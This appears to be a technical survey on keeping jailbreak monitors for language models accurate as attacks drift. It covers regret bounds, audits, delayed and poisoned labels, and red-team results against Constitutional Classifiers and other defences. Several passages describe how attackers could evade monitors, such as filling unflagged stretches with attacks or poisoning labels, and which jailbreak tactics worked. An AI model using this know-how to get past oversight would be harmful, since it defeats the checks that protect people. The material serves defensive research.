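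If some classifier in the set is perfect, the expected number of errors depends on a different measure, the effective width. This is roughly one more than the number of surprise attacks an adversary can save through an arbitrarily long run of harmless exchanges. Expected errors stay constant if the effective width is 1, grow like √T if it is larger but finite, and grow in proportion to T if it is infinite. The template example has an effective width of 2.

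Any finite list of monitors has an effective width of 1. If one of 20 monitors is perfect, the operator can flag an exchange whenever any remaining monitor flags it, and discard monitors that a review proves wrong. This rule never misses an attack and raises at most 19 false alarms, but it relies on the strong assumption that one monitor is perfect.

In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026), the learner chooses the order in which it judges a fixed set of n items. If some classifier is perfect, errors can now grow at four possible rates instead of three. The new rate has no upper limit but is no faster than log n. If no classifier is perfect, regret of about √n is possible whenever the VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of items that the classifiers can label in every possible way. Thresholds on a score have a VC dimension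 of 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension, so they become learnable once the learner controls the order. An operator can't reorder live traffic but could choose the order when reviewing stored logs.

### Changes that nobody sees

The results so far concern the single best monitor over the whole run. As noted earlier, strong adaptivity is impossible for a learner that sees only the loss of the candidate it follows. Daniely and colleagues proved that no such learner can guarantee regret of order τ^(1−ε) on every stretch of τ rounds, for any ε > 0, even if the bound may include extra factors of log T.

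The proof uses two candidates. The first always has a loss of 0.5 and the second always has a loss of 1.

1. A learner whose regret is at most k can try the second candidate at most 2k times on average, since each trial adds 0.5 to its regret.
2. Cut the run into 4k equal stretches. In at least one of them, the learner tries the second candidate half a time or less on average, so there is at least an even chance that it never does.
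3. Now change the second candidate's loss to 0 during that stretch only. A learner that never tries it sees nothing unusual, and loses 0.5 more per round than it needed to.

With a million rounds and k = 1,000, the stretch is 250 rounds long. The learner has good reason to neglect the second candidate, but doing so keeps it from detecting the change.

The same argument works for apple tasting. Suppose all traffic is harmless and a false alarm adds a loss of 1. A monitor with regret of at most 1,000 over a million exchanges can flag at most 1,000 of them on average. Some stretch of 500 exchanges then has at least an even chance of containing no flags. An attacker who knows the algorithm could fill that stretch with attacks, and at least half the time all of them would get through and the operator's records would not show it. If a false alarm adds a smaller loss, the monitor can flag more often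 and these stretches get shorter.

Shifting regret guarantees are still possible when the learner sees only its own loss. Daniely and colleagues give a bound of order √(TmN(ln N + ln T)) for m changes among N candidates over T rounds. With ten changes, 20 candidates and a million rounds, this is about 58,000 before constant factors, compared with 8,900 for Fixed Share with full feedback.

### Would a second query help?

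*Adaptive Regret for Bandits Made Possible* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) showed that one extra observation per round is enough to restore strong adaptivity. Its algorithm, StABL, draws two candidates at random each round, before it sees any losses. It follows the first and suffers its loss. It observes the second's loss without suffering it, and uses only that observation to update its weights.

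StABL runs copies of a simpler learner on the same kind of intervals as SAOL. The second draw favours candidates that at least one copy rates highly, which keeps the estimated losses from varying too much. Its regret over a stretch of τ rounds is of order √(τN log N) × (log T)^1.5. The learner can look at a neglected candidate without adding to its regret, so the proof by Daniely and colleagues no longer applies.

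For a monitor, a second query would mean running another candidate on the exchange without acting on its verdict, then finding out whether the verdict was right. Running the candidate is easy, but checking its verdict requires the true label of every exchange, including those that everyone believes harmless. An operator with all those labels could score every candidate that gave a verdict, and could use SAOL or CBCE instead. The two-query result would therefore save computation, by running two candidates per exchange instead of 20, but it wouldn't reduce the reviewing. Its bound is also loose. With 20 candidates and a million rounds, it guarantees nothing on stretches shorter than about 158,000 rounds, even before counting the unstated constants.

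### What a random audit finds

An operator who can't label every exchange can review a random sample of those the monitor passed. Unlike flagging exchanges at random, this silent audit doesn't block anyone's request, though it finds attacks too late to stop them.

Suppose the monitor passes a million exchanges a day and one in 100,000 is a missed attack, which makes ten a day. A 1% audit covers 10,000 exchanges a day and finds one attack every ten days on average. About 100 attacks get through for each one the audit finds.

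The ratio of missed attacks to discovered ones depends only on the audit rate. If a new tactic makes misses ten times as common, the first discovery comes after about one day instead of ten, but still after about 100 missed attacks. Finding nothing is also weak evidence that nothing is wrong. At the original miss rate, the audit has a 5% chance of finding nothing in 30 days, during which about 300 attacks get through.

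If each review takes a minute, this audit needs 21 people working eight-hour days. If they mistake one in 1,000 harmless exchanges for an attack, they report ten false discoveries a day, or 100 for every real one, so somebody has to check their findings. A language model could do the reading much more cheaply, but it might miss the same attacks as the monitor.

Auditing suspicious exchanges more often would help. If half of the missed attacks were among the 1% of passed exchanges with the highest probe scores, reading that 1% would find five attacks a day for the same effort. But it would never find an attack with a low probe score, so part of the audit should stay random.

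### The price of fewer labels

Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2004), in *Minimizing Regret with Label Efficient Prediction*, studied how regret depends on the number of labels. The learner asks for each label with probability n/T, so it gets about n labels in total, and divides the losses it observes by that probability. This keeps the estimates correct on average. Hedge then has expected regret of at most

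T √(2 ln N / n).

If the operator labels n of T exchanges and chooses among N candidates, the regret bound on the labelled exchanges is of order √(n ln N). Each labelled exchange stands for T/n exchanges, so the bound over all of them is of order T√((ln N)/n). With 20 candidates and a million exchanges, the bound is about 7,700 if the operator labels 10% of exchanges and 24,500 if it labels 1%. With every label, Hedge's bound is about 1,200. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (Castro, Hellström and van Erven, 2023) cites a lower bound of the same order, so a better choice of which exchanges to label can't improve the rate in the worst case.

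Small-loss bounds weaken more. If the best sequence of monitors makes no errors, the earlier proof still works when the operator labels only a random share of exchanges, but the bound is divided by that share. The table shows this for 20 monitors and 100 million exchanges containing 10,000 attacks.

| Share of exchanges labelled | Extra errors allowed, best monitor never changes | Extra errors allowed, ten changes |
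|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 204 |
| 10% | 30 | 2,040 |
| 1% | 300 | 20,400 |

With 1% of exchanges labelled, the guarantee is still useful if the best monitor never changes. If the best monitor changes ten times, the guarantee allows twice as many errors as there are attacks. Labelling 10% would fix this, but would require 10 million reviews. The operator also gets labels from reviewing flags, but these add little when the monitor rarely flags a new tactic.

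Ordinary traffic is probably easier than the worst case, because the candidates agree on most exchanges. Castro and colleagues give an algorithm that uses this agreement to reduce the number of labels needed. It obtains the label with probability about 4x(1 − x) plus a small constant, where x is the share of the total weight on candidates that flag the exchange. Its regret bound is the same as Hedge's when Hedge receives every label. If 20 candidates disagree on 1% of a million exchanges, the algorithm needs at most about 11,600 labels on average to keep the regret bound of 1,200. With that many labels chosen at random, the bound would be about 22,700.

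The saving comes from skipping exchanges on which all candidates agree, since labeling those exchanges can't help the algorithm choose between candidates. But they include the attacks that every candidate misses. The algorithm would label only about one in 600 of these exchanges, and an operator who wants to discover new tactics should look at more of them.

Russo, Celli and colleagues (2024), in *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries*, consider reviews that happen before the decision instead of after it. Their motivating example is a platform such as Meta, where several of them worked, which can send only k posts to human experts. Each review teaches the algorithm something and also guarantees a correct decision. With no other feedback, regret is at most

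2 × min( T√(2 ln N / k), T² ln N / k² ).

For 20 candidates and a million posts, this is about 49,000 with 10,000 reviews but only 600 with 100,000, compared with 7,700 when the same 100,000 reviews happen after the fact. To get the lower figure, an AI company would have to hold back a random tenth of its replies until a person had read them.

### Labels that arrive late

If every label arrives d rounds late, the operator can run d + 1 copies of Hedge in rotation, so that each copy receives the label from its last turn before its next turn. Each copy handles T/(d + 1) rounds, and their combined regret is at most √((d + 1) T ln N / 2). For 10,000 labelled attacks and 20 monitors, a delay of 100 attacks raises the bound from 122 extra misses to about 1,230.

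Delays usually vary from label to label. For this case, *Adapting to Delays and Data in Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandits* (2020) credits Quanrud and Khashabi (2015) with regret of order √((T + D) log N), where D is the sum of all the delays. One label that arrives only at the end of the run can add T to D, so later algorithms skip rounds with very long delays and count each as a full error. This works well when a few labels are lost, but not when 99% never arrive.

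Keeping track of unresolved cases also takes resources. *Capacity-Constrained Online Learning with Delays* (2025) studies learners that can track only a limited number of pending rounds, much like a review team with a limited caseload. One of its methods sets a random time limit for each case, which frees capacity but still lets the learner see some of the labels that arrive late.

Strongly adaptive guarantees are still possible when labels are delayed, if every label eventually arrives. *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning with Time-Varying Movement Costs* (Jacobsen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proves a regret bound for every stretch that grows, up to logarithms, with the square root of the stretch's length plus the total delay within it. Earlier bounds depended on the longest delay in the run, so one very late label could spoil the guarantee for every stretch. However, no algorithm can learn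 from an attack wave that ends before its first label arrives, and the bound does not help on such a stretch.

Delay is also a risk for an operator who already trusts a monitor. Testing alternatives may do harm for weeks before the evidence comes in, which Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Prudent-Banker*, call a "hidden debt". Their algorithm starts by following the trusted baseline almost all the time, and moves away only when the baseline's observed losses are worse by more than the missing labels could explain. Against oblivious attackers, its regret is of order √T + √D, up to logarithms, and its regret against the baseline grows only as log D.

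The baseline must give every candidate some probability. An earlier theorem by Tor Lattimore shows that constant regret against one fixed candidate forces regret proportional to T against others, because the learner almost never tries them. The guarantee therefore can't cover a production monitor that always applies the same rule.

### Testing only the uncertain cases

Baharav, Dragazis and Pacchiano (2025), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled*, instead fix an acceptable error rate and minimise the number of labels. In their setting, a hospital either pays to test each patient for a disease or predicts the result. Their algorithm, SCOUT, keeps the share of wrong predictions below a limit α throughout the run, with probability at least 1 − δ.

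SCOUT assumes that the chance of disease is a logistic function of a weighted sum of the patient's features. It estimates the weights and tests patients whose sum is close to zero, where the prediction is least certain. The range around zero starts wide to allow for errors in the estimates and narrows as data accumulate. SCOUT needs only about √T more tests, up to logarithmic factors, than an oracle that knew the weights and the mix of patients. In simulations, its error rate started far below α and rose towards it without exceeding it.

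A monitor with this guarantee would send borderline exchanges to reviewers and decide the rest itself. But SCOUT's proof assumes that patients arrive independently from a fixed distribution, with a fixed relation between features and disease. Baharav and colleagues leave adversarial inputs to future work. If attackers found a way to make an attack look clearly harmless, SCOUT would not send it for review.

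The low base rate of attacks is a second obstacle. If one exchange in 10,000 is an attack, a monitor that passes everything has an error rate of 0.01%. Any α above that would permit that monitor, and the theorem excludes cases where the oracle needs no tests. A monitor would need separate limits on misses and false alarms, which Baharav and colleagues suggest as an extension.

### Poisoned labels

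Attackers can also try to make the labels wrong. They might appeal against correct flags, report harmless exchanges in bulk, or write attacks that fool the reviewer as well as the monitor. (A detector trained on its own labels can mislead itself without their help.)

If the operator labels every round, a few wrong labels do limited damage. Hedge still has low regret on the recorded losses, and each flipped label changes the difference between the algorithm's loss and the comparator's by at most 2, so k flipped labels add at most 2k to the true regret. The proof holds whether the errors are accidental or deliberate. For 10,000 labelled attacks, with the single best monitor as the comparator, 100 flipped labels raise the bound from 122 extra misses to 322.

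Poisoning is much more effective against a sparse audit. When the operator labels 1% of exchanges, each label counts for 100, so each poisoned label can add up to 200 to the regret. Attackers who don't know which exchanges the operator will audit must corrupt 100 on average to affect one label, which is a good reason to keep the selection random and secret.

Randomness also helps with one-sided feedback. Chase and Mehalel analyse the case where the best classifier disagrees with the recorded labels in k rounds, perhaps because attackers poisoned them. For sets of classifiers with a finite effective width above 1, as in the template example, a randomised learner makes about k + √T errors over T rounds and a deterministic one makes about √(kT), ignoring logarithmic factors. With a million rounds and k = 100, that is about 1,100 errors against 10,000.

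The deterministic learner does worse because one review no longer shows whether a template is harmless. Up to k reviews could be false, so the learner has to check each template more than k times to be sure. An adversary who can predict the checks could present 100 templates in turn, each for 10,000 rounds. If the learner checks each one 100 times, it raises 10,000 false alarms. If it checks some template less often, that template could be the attack, and every check of it could return a false label. The learner would then miss almost all of its 10,000 appearances.

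These bounds are useful only while k is small compared with T. If attackers can corrupt a fixed share of the labels, k grows in proportion to T, and the guaranteed regret per round no longer shrinks as T grows.

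## Do jailbreak tactics drift, and does updating the monitor help?

Jailbreaks change over time. In one ten-month dataset, a detector's miss rate on jailbreaks rose from 0.2% to 5.5% without updates. Updating prevents most of this increase, but the benefit comes from training new detectors on new attacks, whereas the algorithms in the earlier sections only choose among existing detectors. None of the studies below computed regret, although some of the data needed for it are public.

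### How fast do attacks change?

For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated February to December 2023. They kept only universal jailbreaks, which are written by hand and work in a single message with any harmful request attached. The detector whose miss rate rose to 5.5% is a small Llama model that they fine-tuned on the first month of data and then froze. They assume that attackers neither know about the detector nor try to evade it.

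The drift is partly simulated. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks are samples from just 76 templates that users posted on the website JailbreakChat. For each day, Piet and colleagues drew ten templates, with about half the draws favouring those with the most votes on the site, as a novice might, and the rest favouring those gaining votes fastest, as an experienced user might. Only about 900 jailbreaks are dated examples from forums such as Reddit and Discord. The data are also three years old and leave out automated attacks and attacks spread over several messages.

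*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) found much less change. The study used public datasets with more than two million conversations and measured several kinds of complexity, including word variety, compressibility and predictability. Users' messages became neither more complex nor more toxic over time. The assistants' replies became less toxic in June 2023, probably because of model updates. Creo and colleagues conclude that jailbreaking is not an endless arms race.

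Their trend over time rests on one dataset, WildChat, and they count a message as a jailbreak attempt only if it is automatically scored as toxic. A polite request in code words wouldn't count. The two findings are also compatible. One role-play script can replace another without being more complex, and a detector that has learned the first script's wording may miss the second.

Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company, sells a monitor for language models. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company had to add 15 new kinds of threat to the monitor in two months, between April and June 2026. Some were new disguises, such as rewriting a request in classical Chinese or mathematical symbols, and others were new subjects that the monitor hadn't been trained to flag, such as help with gambling. New subjects can reflect changes in what customers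 want blocked as well as changes in what attackers do.

Ordinary use varies too. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that a threshold set on curated harmless prompts may produce a very different false-alarm rate on real users' conversations. This is a problem for JailbreaksOverTime's strictest results, which allow false alarms on only 0.1% of harmless prompts, or about 20 in a set of 19,650.

### Retraining on the monitor's own labels

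Piet and colleagues then used human labels for only the first month of data. Each week after that, the current detector labelled that week's prompts, and the team trained a new detector on all the labels so far, treating them as correct.

| Detector | Jailbreaks missed at 1% false alarms | Jailbreaks missed at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
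| Retrained weekly on human labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Self-training worked as well as having people label everything. This can happen when the detector already classifies nearly every new prompt correctly, because nearly all the labels it learns from are then correct. The jailbreaks drifted slowly enough for the detector to stay that accurate, and its confidence on them fell only gradually. Repetition probably helped too, since the same templates came back day after day with different requests attached.

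No regret bound applies to this method, because the learner gets no true labels after the first month. If the detector confidently labels an attack harmless, the attack enters the training data with that label. Several variations on the method did worse than no retraining. The table gives misses at a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Starting data | Variation | Missed after self-training | Missed if never retrained |
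|---|---|---|---|
| One week | Weekly retraining | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| One week | Monthly retraining | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| One week | Retraining every two months | 3.7% | 2.0% |
| One month | Training on the most uncertain half of the data | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| One month | Training on the most uncertain tenth | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| One month | Small classifier on top of a frozen model | 4.4% | 3.6% |

The differences are mostly small, and Piet and colleagues ran each variation only once. In the main experiment, the result for the never-retrained detector was uncertain by about two percentage points. At a stricter false-alarm rate of 0.3%, weekly self-training from one week of data still reduced misses from 4.5% to 2.7%. But retraining on human labels kept misses at 0.3% or below wherever they tried it, so the problem was the detector's own labels, not the retraining. The last row, a small classifier on a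 frozen model, is relevant to production systems because it resembles the probes that Anthropic and Google use.

A regret guarantee could limit the damage from a bad update. An operator could keep the frozen detector and run Hedge to choose between it and the self-trained one. About 3,800 jailbreaks arrive after the first week. If the operator labels all of them, Hedge's bound is about 36 more misses than the better detector makes, or 1% of the attacks. The detector retrained every two months missed about 65 more than the frozen one, so the guarantee would have roughly halved the worst case. However, an operator with all those labels could retrain on them and miss far fewer.

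### Learning from a few examples

The idea of patching a monitor quickly goes back to *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024). Attackers had broken some new defences within hours of release, so Peng and colleagues proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block the whole class each belongs to after seeing a few examples. Their best method uses a language model to turn one successful jailbreak into up to 1,000 variants with other harmful requests, then fine-tunes an input classifier on these variants and harmless prompts.

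"Rapid Response: Mitigating LLM Jailbreaks with a Few Examples" reports tests of six jailbreaking strategies. After a classifier was trained on one example of each strategy and generated variants of those examples, the success rate of new attacks fell by a factor of more than 240. For modified versions of the strategies, such as Morse code in place of a Caesar cipher, it fell by a factor of more than 15. The classifier's threshold was set to keep the refusal rate about the same. Without the generated variants, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time across both test sets, compared with 1.3% with them.

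Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can recognise successful jailbreaks afterwards and so label missed attacks, but operators usually lack such labels. The paper also cautions that fast patching may not be enough where a single harmful reply can do great damage.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) designed *AdaptiveGuard* to spot new attacks without relying on people. Its monitor, a small GPT-2 model, measures how far each prompt's internal representation lies from its training data, and a large distance triggers an update. Across ten types of attack, the monitor reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates (range 2 to 38), each using one prompt. The best rate wasn't always 100%, and detection of attacks written in Base64 or Zulu took longer to improve and often levelled off at a lower rate.

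AdaptiveGuard lost little performance on its original task. Its F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, stayed at about 85% on ordinary prompts, compared with 80% when all of the model's parameters were updated instead of a small added set. It's less clear whether the monitor could still detect earlier attacks, because the main test reset the model before each new attack type. A second test updated one model on all ten types in turn, but apparently didn't retest earlier types after later updates.

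Every prompt in these updates was a jailbreak, but live traffic would also include ordinary prompts. The reported precision and recall imply that the novelty check also flagged about 33 of 954 familiar prompts, or 3.5%. At those rates, if one exchange in 10,000 were an attack and every attack were new, a million exchanges would trigger about 95 updates on attacks and 35,000 on ordinary prompts. The operator would therefore need to check the labels before updating.

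The model's replies can supply some of these labels. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with one check that reads the prompt and a second that reads the reply. When the second catches an attack that the first missed, the system saves the prompt and compares later prompts with it. Average detection rose from 3.3% with nothing saved to 80% after about 90 attack prompts. A monitor that already works would have less to gain, and the system learns nothing from attacks that pass both checks.

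*Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin, 2025) tests a defence that keeps learning while automated attackers revise their prompts against it. A small model rewrites each prompt before it reaches the main model, and learns from the prompts that the main model refuses. With Llama 3 as the main model, five kinds of attack succeeded on average 94% of the time with no defence, 55% with a fixed rewriter and 32% with one that kept learning.

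Automated attackers send many near-copies of the same prompt, which could pull the rewriter too far in one direction. Kaneko and colleagues therefore weaken any update that points the same way as recent ones. Without this step, attacks succeeded about 11 percentage points more often. But the rewriter treats every refused prompt as harmful, so it learns nothing from successful attacks, and a mistaken refusal could make similar mistakes more likely. Replaying labelled examples from the original training data may limit this. Online learning made replies to harmless prompts only slightly worse.

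In Sangfor's system, a person confirms each new threat before an update begins, partly to make the system harder to poison. Language models then use at least 30 examples to write about 4,000 labelled training prompts, half of them harmful. The system retrains the monitor on the most useful of these prompts, along with data it kept from earlier rounds. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did everything by hand. The system handled 14 of the 15 new threats. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language with little training data, and staff took over.

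A new version goes live only if its F1 score is at least 95% on the new threat and no more than five points lower on any earlier one. Under this rule, losses could add up over several versions, but they have been small so far. The score on the first threat was 96.7% when Sangfor added it and 96.2% five versions later.

### Noticing that an attack is new

Fast updates help only if a person or a program detects the new attack. Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard on six of Sangfor's threats. Its novelty check flagged nothing from two kinds of misinformation, which read like ordinary text, so AdaptiveGuard never learned to block them. On the other four threats, the check flagged only 20% to 60% of the training prompts, compared with 95.5% of jailbreaks in its developers' own tests.

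Piet and colleagues instead detect jailbreaks by their effects. If the model's reply to a prompt is harmful, a language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the request. The system then tries the suspected jailbreak with ten other harmful requests, and counts it as a jailbreak if the replies contain at least five different kinds of harm. They tested this on two automated attacks that were not in the dataset. Among prompts that produced a harmful reply, the system caught 79% of those from one attack and 51% from the other, while the self-trained detector caught 14% and 10%.

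This method finds an attack only after it has worked, and it misses harm that the moderation tool doesn't recognise. It was also less accurate on familiar jailbreaks, missing 4.1% of those that produced harmful replies, at a 1% false-alarm rate. Its main use is to find attacks that the self-trained detector would label as harmless.

Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, look for new methods in a stream of attacks. They divide the stream into segments that each use one attack method, with abrupt switches between segments, which is close to the setting of shifting regret. Their alarm compares the average of the last ten prompts with each known method and goes off if none fits for three steps in a row. It detected 46% of unseen methods, and an alternative that uses the whole history detected 65%. Adding either alarm to an existing monitor raised the share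 of originally successful jailbreaks that were caught by 7 to 10 percentage points.

Qian and colleagues don't want an alarm when attackers switch between two known methods. Fixed Share is most useful in that case, because the operator may already have a good candidate for each method. It helps less with a new method, which every candidate may miss.

An alarm for ordinary traffic is harder to build. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tests an alarm that compares the distribution of a classifier's recent scores with an earlier sample. It detected 87% of artificial shifts, after about 40 exchanges on average, but those shifts replaced harmless prompts with mostly harmful ones. If one exchange in 10,000 is an attack, a window of 100 exchanges usually contains none, so a change of tactics would barely affect the scores. Leong also found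 that false alarms rose more than fivefold on mixed production traffic unless the operator recalibrated the alarm.

### Which regret assumptions do the tests meet?

| Source | How the attacks change | Do attackers react to the monitor? | What the monitor learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piet and colleagues | Gradually, over ten months | No | Its own labels |
| Peng and colleagues | Six strategies, with prepared variants | No | One successful example of each strategy |
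| Yang and colleagues, on AdaptiveGuard | Abruptly, one type at a time | No | Jailbreaks that look unfamiliar |
| Kaneko and colleagues | Prompt by prompt | Yes | Refused prompts |
| Ming and colleagues | New threats about every four days | Possibly | Threats that staff confirm |

Ordinary regret has its intended meaning only when attackers don't react to the monitor. It is unclear whether attackers reacted in Sangfor's case, because each update responded to a threat that had got past the live monitor, and attackers may have chosen that threat because it got past.

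These tests also don't use a fixed list of candidates. Each retraining creates a new detector, and the tests usually compare it with the old one or a rival product. The results show that updating can help, but not how close the updated monitor came to the best available sequence of detectors.

### Replaying dated attacks

An operator could measure this directly with past traffic:

1. Collect dated attacks and harmless exchanges, label them as accurately as possible and keep them in order.
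2. Freeze N detectors, including old versions of the monitor, and set their thresholds using only earlier harmless traffic.
3. Run every detector on every exchange and record its loss.
4. Compute the total loss of the best single detector and of the best sequence with at most m changes.
5. Run Hedge, Fixed Share and a strongly adaptive algorithm through the same exchanges and compare their losses.
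6. Repeat step 5 with only the labels that the operator would have had at the time, such as those from flagged exchanges or a 1% audit.

Step 4 gives the tracking gain, and step 5 gives each algorithm's shifting regret. For a fair comparison, neither the algorithm nor the comparator should use a detector before the date that detector was trained. Like ordinary regret, the replay is informative only about attackers who don't react.

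Ming and colleagues publish enough scores for a rough version. They tested eight frozen monitors from other developers, and each version of Sangfor's own, on six of the new threats. Averaging the F1 scores gives:

| Choice of monitor | Mean F1 |
|---|---|
| Best single frozen monitor | 72.9% |
| Best frozen monitor for each threat | 76.4% |
| Sangfor's live version when each threat arrived | 63.9% |
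| Sangfor's version after the update for that threat | 98.1% |
| Sangfor's final version, on all six threats | 97.9% |

Perfect switching among the frozen monitors would have gained only 3.5 F1 points, while training on the new threats gained far more. Switching among Sangfor's own versions would also have added little, because the final version is almost as good on each threat as the best earlier one. The threats had all got past Sangfor's live monitor, which biases the comparison against Sangfor before the updates and in its favour after them. These differences are also not regret, because F1 scores don't add up over exchanges as losses do.

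JailbreaksOverTime gives an idea of how much a regret guarantee would have helped. Suppose the operator adds a newly trained detector each month, ending with nine candidates and eight changes, and about 3,500 jailbreaks arrive after the first month. At the 0.1% false-alarm rate, the original detector would miss about 147 of them. Fixed Share's standard bound allows 366 more misses than the best sequence of detectors, so it can't guarantee any improvement. If the newest detector always misses 0.3% of jailbreaks, the small-loss bound limits the total to about 112 misses, which guarantees an improvement only if the operator labels every jailbreak and tunes the algorithm well.

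Switching to the newest detector each month would result in about ten misses. If new versions are reliably better, the operator doesn't need a learning algorithm to choose between them. An algorithm with a regret guarantee is more useful when an update might make the monitor worse, as self-training sometimes did, and the operator has enough true labels to tell whether it did.

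## Is any available monitor good enough to be worth matching?

The best monitors stop nearly all known kinds of jailbreak, so they are worth matching on those. But skilled attackers with enough time have broken most rigorously tested monitors. A regret guarantee gives no protection against an attack that every candidate monitor misses, however fast the algorithm learns.

### What zero regret leaves in place

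Suppose n attacks arrive, the best candidate misses a share q of them, and the algorithm makes at most R more misses than that candidate. The algorithm then misses at most a share

q + R/n

of the attacks. On a long run R/n shrinks towards zero, but q stays where it is. If every candidate misses 90% of attacks, an algorithm with zero regret misses at least 90% too.

An algorithm can beat its best single candidate if different candidates catch different attacks. Fixed Share did this in the two-monitor example, where its regret against the best single monitor was −936. But an algorithm that always acts on some candidate's verdict misses at least q₀, the share of attacks that every candidate misses. If ten monitors each catch a different tenth of the attacks, q = 90% and q₀ = 0, but with ten copies of one such monitor, q₀ is also 90% and no learning algorithm can improve on that.

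With 20 monitors, 10,000 labelled attacks and ten changes of best monitor, Fixed Share's standard bound is 748 extra misses, or 7.5% of the attacks. If the best sequence of monitors misses 90% of attacks, the guarantee allows up to 97.5% to be missed. If the best sequence misses 1%, the guarantee allows 8.5%, nearly all of it from the regret term. The small-loss bound lowers this to 3.3% with ideal tuning. The guarantee is useful only if the candidate monitors are good, and red-teaming is the main source of evidence about how good they are.

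### Tests of the first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic published the results of three tests of its earlier monitor, which checked requests and replies separately. In the first, it invited outsiders to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which here meant one method that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions about weapons. In two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and nobody succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power to be practical.

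Anthropic then built a version that used less compute and refused less, and tested it on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. The share of prompts that worked fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them, so about one in twenty of the attacks that would have worked on the model alone also got past the classifiers. This comes close to measuring q, though only for attacks that Anthropic generated and that did not change in response to the monitor.

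In February 2025, Anthropic opened a week-long public demo that challenged participants to get past its monitor on eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours and more than 300,000 chats on it. No one passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods a universal jailbreak and another borderline. The most effective methods included ciphers, role-play and innocent-sounding substitutes for chemical names.

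The demo was easier for attackers than real misuse in two ways. Participants learned from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough to be dangerous, which a real attacker could find out only by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in production it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them. In the monitoring game's terms, the demo tested one fixed candidate against reactive attackers.

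### Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham and colleagues used much the same method to compare four systems, the last of which was the probe-and-classifier system that Anthropic deployed. Attackers again had eight questions about weapons, with prizes of up to $35,000. A language model graded each answer against a rubric based on what a model without safeguards would say, and an answer passed if it scored at least half as well as that model would. An attack that got more than five passing answers counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

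| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Methods that passed all eight questions | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on request and reply | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

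The final system withstood about 1,736 hours of attack. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find.

The counts are too small to rank the systems with much confidence. If the final system were no better than the first one in the table, 198,000 attempts would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. There is no clear improvement over the single exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the test for the last two systems. They replaced four of the questions and gave attackers sample questions with their grading rubrics, which probably made the attackers more effective. The reduction in computing power is much more certain, since the final system uses about 3.5% as much as the first.

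Bounty participants can miss universal jailbreaks. They found none in 569,000 attempts against the system with two classifiers in sequence. Expert red-teamers working outside the bounty found some, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

Cunningham and colleagues also ran detectors on about 7,000 saved exchanges from human red-teamers whose attacks they had never used in training. At a threshold that refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations, their best probe missed about 1.4% of attacks, and a combination of the probe and a small classifier missed fewer. Like the 4.4% above, the 1.4% is a rate per attack on a fixed collection, so it is more useful for estimating q than the number of vulnerabilities found in a bounty.

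### Attackers with more tries

Testing against a fixed collection of attacks can make a defence look far stronger than it is. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got past 12 recent defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero.

Production monitors are harder to break but not immune. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in February 2026, reports an automated attack that found universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers with about 660,000 queries and against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 with about 800,000. The attack took months to develop and ran on accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban. The institute advises operators to look for suspicious patterns across many exchanges, because improving a classifier that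 judges one exchange at a time may not be enough.

The number of tries an attacker gets can change the result even with far fewer queries. *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li presented at the ICML conference in 2026, had language models attack other language models in 21 scenarios. The attacker could read each reply and change its approach, while the defender treated every message as a new conversation. Attackers succeeded 0–1% of the time when only their first message counted and 8.3–19.0% when they had 15 rounds.

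Some of that increase may come from repetition alone, since an attacker with a 1% chance of success per try has a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 independent tries. The size of the gap matters more to an operator than its cause. All of these defenders would look nearly perfect on a test that scores only first messages.

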